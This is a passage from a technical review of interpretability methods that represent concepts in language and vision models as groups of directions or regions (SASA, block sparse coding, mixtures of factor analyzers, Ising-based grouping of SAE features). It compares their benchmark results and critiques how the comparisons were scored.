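2. The method keeps the s groups whose lists of numbers have the greatest length and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each number by its direction and adds up the results.

The method doesn't penalize using all the directions in an active group, so tiling a curve that fits inside one group has no advantage. A further penalty shrinks any unnecessary dimensions in a group.

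On GPT-2, SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active, so it had as many directions and active strengths as the ordinary SAEs. For each measure, the table compares SASA with the best of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's prediction quality with reconstructed activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption (strict measure) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
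| Absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of verbal descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first-letter result is the fairest evidence for SASA, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored single numbers in the code for every method. For families such as weekdays and colors, they compared a whole SASA group with individual SAE features, which favors SASA.

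The test of identifying family members has a similar bias. For each family, it used the one SASA group or up to six SAE features that best detected the family as a whole. A feature that fires only on Mondays misses the other weekdays, so this rule tends to leave out the features that distinguish the days. The 68.9 percent figure may therefore understate how much of this information the ordinary code contains.

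Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised average absorption from 11.3 to 13.9 percent for first letters and from 23.9 to 43.4 percent for the families. The width of a group therefore matters most for concepts with several members, and researchers have to choose it before training. The penalty on unneeded dimensions only partly corrects a bad choice. On synthetic data, it reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2.

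Groups are also harder to name. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions inside it. The label "time" would fit, but the group isn't a single concept in the way that "mentions Monday" is. Rotating the directions inside a group and adjusting the numbers to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. If a group contained two concepts that the model stores separately, the method would not show which directions belong to which concept.

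Dalili and Mahdavi also used SASA to steer Mistral-7B. Where the next word should be a month, removing the month group's part of the activation lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Adding a vector from the group to the activations on other prompts raised that probability from 5.6 to 78.7 percent. Random vectors and vectors from the weekday group had little effect. The removal shows that the model uses information in the group. But the addition used a single direction and counted any month as a success, so it doesn't test whether the group is better for steering than an ordinary feature.

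### Evidence from vision models

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, give a probabilistic argument for groups, which they call blocks. Suppose each block is absent most of the time and otherwise equally likely to be at any point within a ball of fixed size. If the directions are known, the most probable code minimizes

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

This is the same kind of derivation as the one for ordinary SAEs, and it keeps much of the independence assumption. The numbers within a block can vary together freely, but under the prior, different blocks and different positions are still independent.

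They built three versions. The first selects the blocks with the greatest length, much like SASA. The second also requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The third reduces the length of every block by a fixed amount and drops those that reach zero.

On sums of known shapes, a single block from these methods recovered a shape with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, while a TopK SAE scored 0.53. The data matched the assumptions of the block methods. The SAE was also at a disadvantage if each of its features was scored alone, because one direction can explain at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle and a third of the variance of an evenly covered sphere.

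Fel and colleagues compared methods on DINOv3, a large image model, by description length, the number of bits needed to record an activation to a given accuracy. Reconstruction alone would be an unfair test because it always improves as blocks get wider. Much of the saving from using blocks is in listing which units are active. With the sizes used for SASA on GPT-2, for example, it takes about 179 bits to say which 20 of 4,096 groups are active, but about 1,089 bits to say which 120 of 24,576 features are. However, wider blocks have more numbers to record, which adds bits. The total was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions, and lower than for single directions at every dictionary size and budget. Even when blocks were allowed 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used only about three.

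To test blocks against a property they could control, Fel and colleagues also rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and searched for blocks that varied with the lighting. One block's length tracked the measured brightness at every height of the sun, and another responded to cast shadows regardless of the object. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a single block covered curves of every orientation, while individual neurons and SAE features each covered a narrow range.

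These are good reasons to model concepts as groups in vision. Fel and colleagues doubt that the method would work as well if applied directly to language, since its assumptions may not match language's hierarchical and temporal structure. The GPT-2 results for SASA suggest that modeling groups helps with some concepts in language, but they cover only one small model and a few families of words.

### Regions with their own directions

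All of these methods describe an activation as a sum. *From Directions to Regions* instead starts from where the activation is. It uses a mixture of factor analyzers, or MFA, an older statistical model that divides activation space into regions. In region k, an activation has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

The vector μₖ is the region's center, and Wₖ contains a few directions in which activations in that region tend to vary. Training adjusts each region's center, directions and frequency to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the model computes the probability that it belongs to each region.

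The researchers trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten directions per region. The regions varied in breadth. One covered film genres, with directions that separated fantasy from crime and television, and another covered only the word "National". The largest MFAs have about 352,000 vectors, over five times as many as an SAE with 32,768 features has in its encoder and decoder combined.

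They tested the regions on a public benchmark that measures whether a method can find and change one piece of information in a model. In some tasks the target is a fact about a city, such as its continent, and in the multiple-choice task it is the position of the correct answer. Labeled examples determine which parts of each method's code to change. The table gives the scores, including those of DAS, which learns the relevant directions directly from labeled examples.

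| Task | Principal components | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
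| Llama: multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAE on every task, although principal components beat both on the multiple-choice questions with Llama. The researchers trained the MFA on the benchmark's own training examples. If the SAEs were trained on general text, as public SAEs usually are, some of MFA's advantage may come from the difference in training data.

Using only the centers barely changed Gemma's scores on the city tasks but lowered its multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. The facts about a city therefore depend mostly on which region the activation is in, while the position of an answer depends on variation within regions.

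To steer the model, the researchers moved an activation partway toward a region's center. On a scale that combines fluency with presence of the concept, the median score was roughly double that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. Prompting and a method trained on labeled data still did better. Moving toward a center also weakens everything else in the activation. This matters little after the short prompt they used, "I think that", but it could matter much more in the middle of a long document.

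The main weakness of regions is that they don't combine. The probabilities that an activation belongs to each region add up to 1, so they express uncertainty about which region it belongs to and can't represent two concepts as both present. To represent ten languages and seven weekdays in every combination, a method based purely on regions needs 70 regions, while a method that adds directions together needs only 17 directions. The ten directions inside each region reduce this problem, but the method still has to learn the same variation separately in different regions.

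Other researchers' tests confirm that averaging the regions' contributions makes an MFA less accurate. In Fel and colleagues' test with sums of known shapes, the MFA's R² rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when they added the contributions instead. In the study of curves in Llama 3.1 8B, an MFA explained about 55 percent of the variance, while every ordinary SAE explained at least 84 percent. Several regions can also each cover part of the same concept. A language model judged that 61 percent of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors.

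### Grouping the features of an ordinary SAE

Researchers can look for groups of related features in an ordinary SAE without training a new kind of model. Engels and colleagues did this in GPT-2 by grouping features with similar directions. This approach can miss features that belong together, because two features that span a circle can be perpendicular, and features that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions.

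*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* therefore groups features by when they are active. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The method fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero if features i and j are independent once the states of all the other features are known, so two features that fire together only because each is linked to a third have zero coupling. Features that capture a curve together should have positive couplings, since they are all active at once, while features that shatter a curve should have negative couplings, since they fire on different parts of it. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

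After fitting the model, the researchers split the features into groups with strong positive or negative couplings and checked whether the codes in each group varied in only a few dimensions. On the synthetic shapes, the groups were clearest at budgets of about 8 to 16. On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the method found groups for temperature, colors and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

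There is little evidence that this works better than simpler methods. The researchers compared ways of measuring similarity on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three concepts, but the probability that one feature fires when another does worked about as well as the Ising couplings. This probability is also much easier to compute, since the Ising model has to fit a coupling for each pair of features, and an SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs. Neither measure can distinguish a curve from two separate concepts that often occur together, such as "is in French" and "mentions Paris".

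The researchers describe grouping as a workaround until better methods exist. Grouping keeps the advantages of ordinary SAEs, which reconstruct activations more accurately than SASA or MFA and whose features are easier to describe than SASA's groups. It would also be a better baseline for methods that train groups directly. If researchers grouped an ordinary SAE's features by co-activation and scored each group as a unit, they could tell how much of SASA's advantage on weekdays and colors comes from training the directions together and how much from scoring them together.
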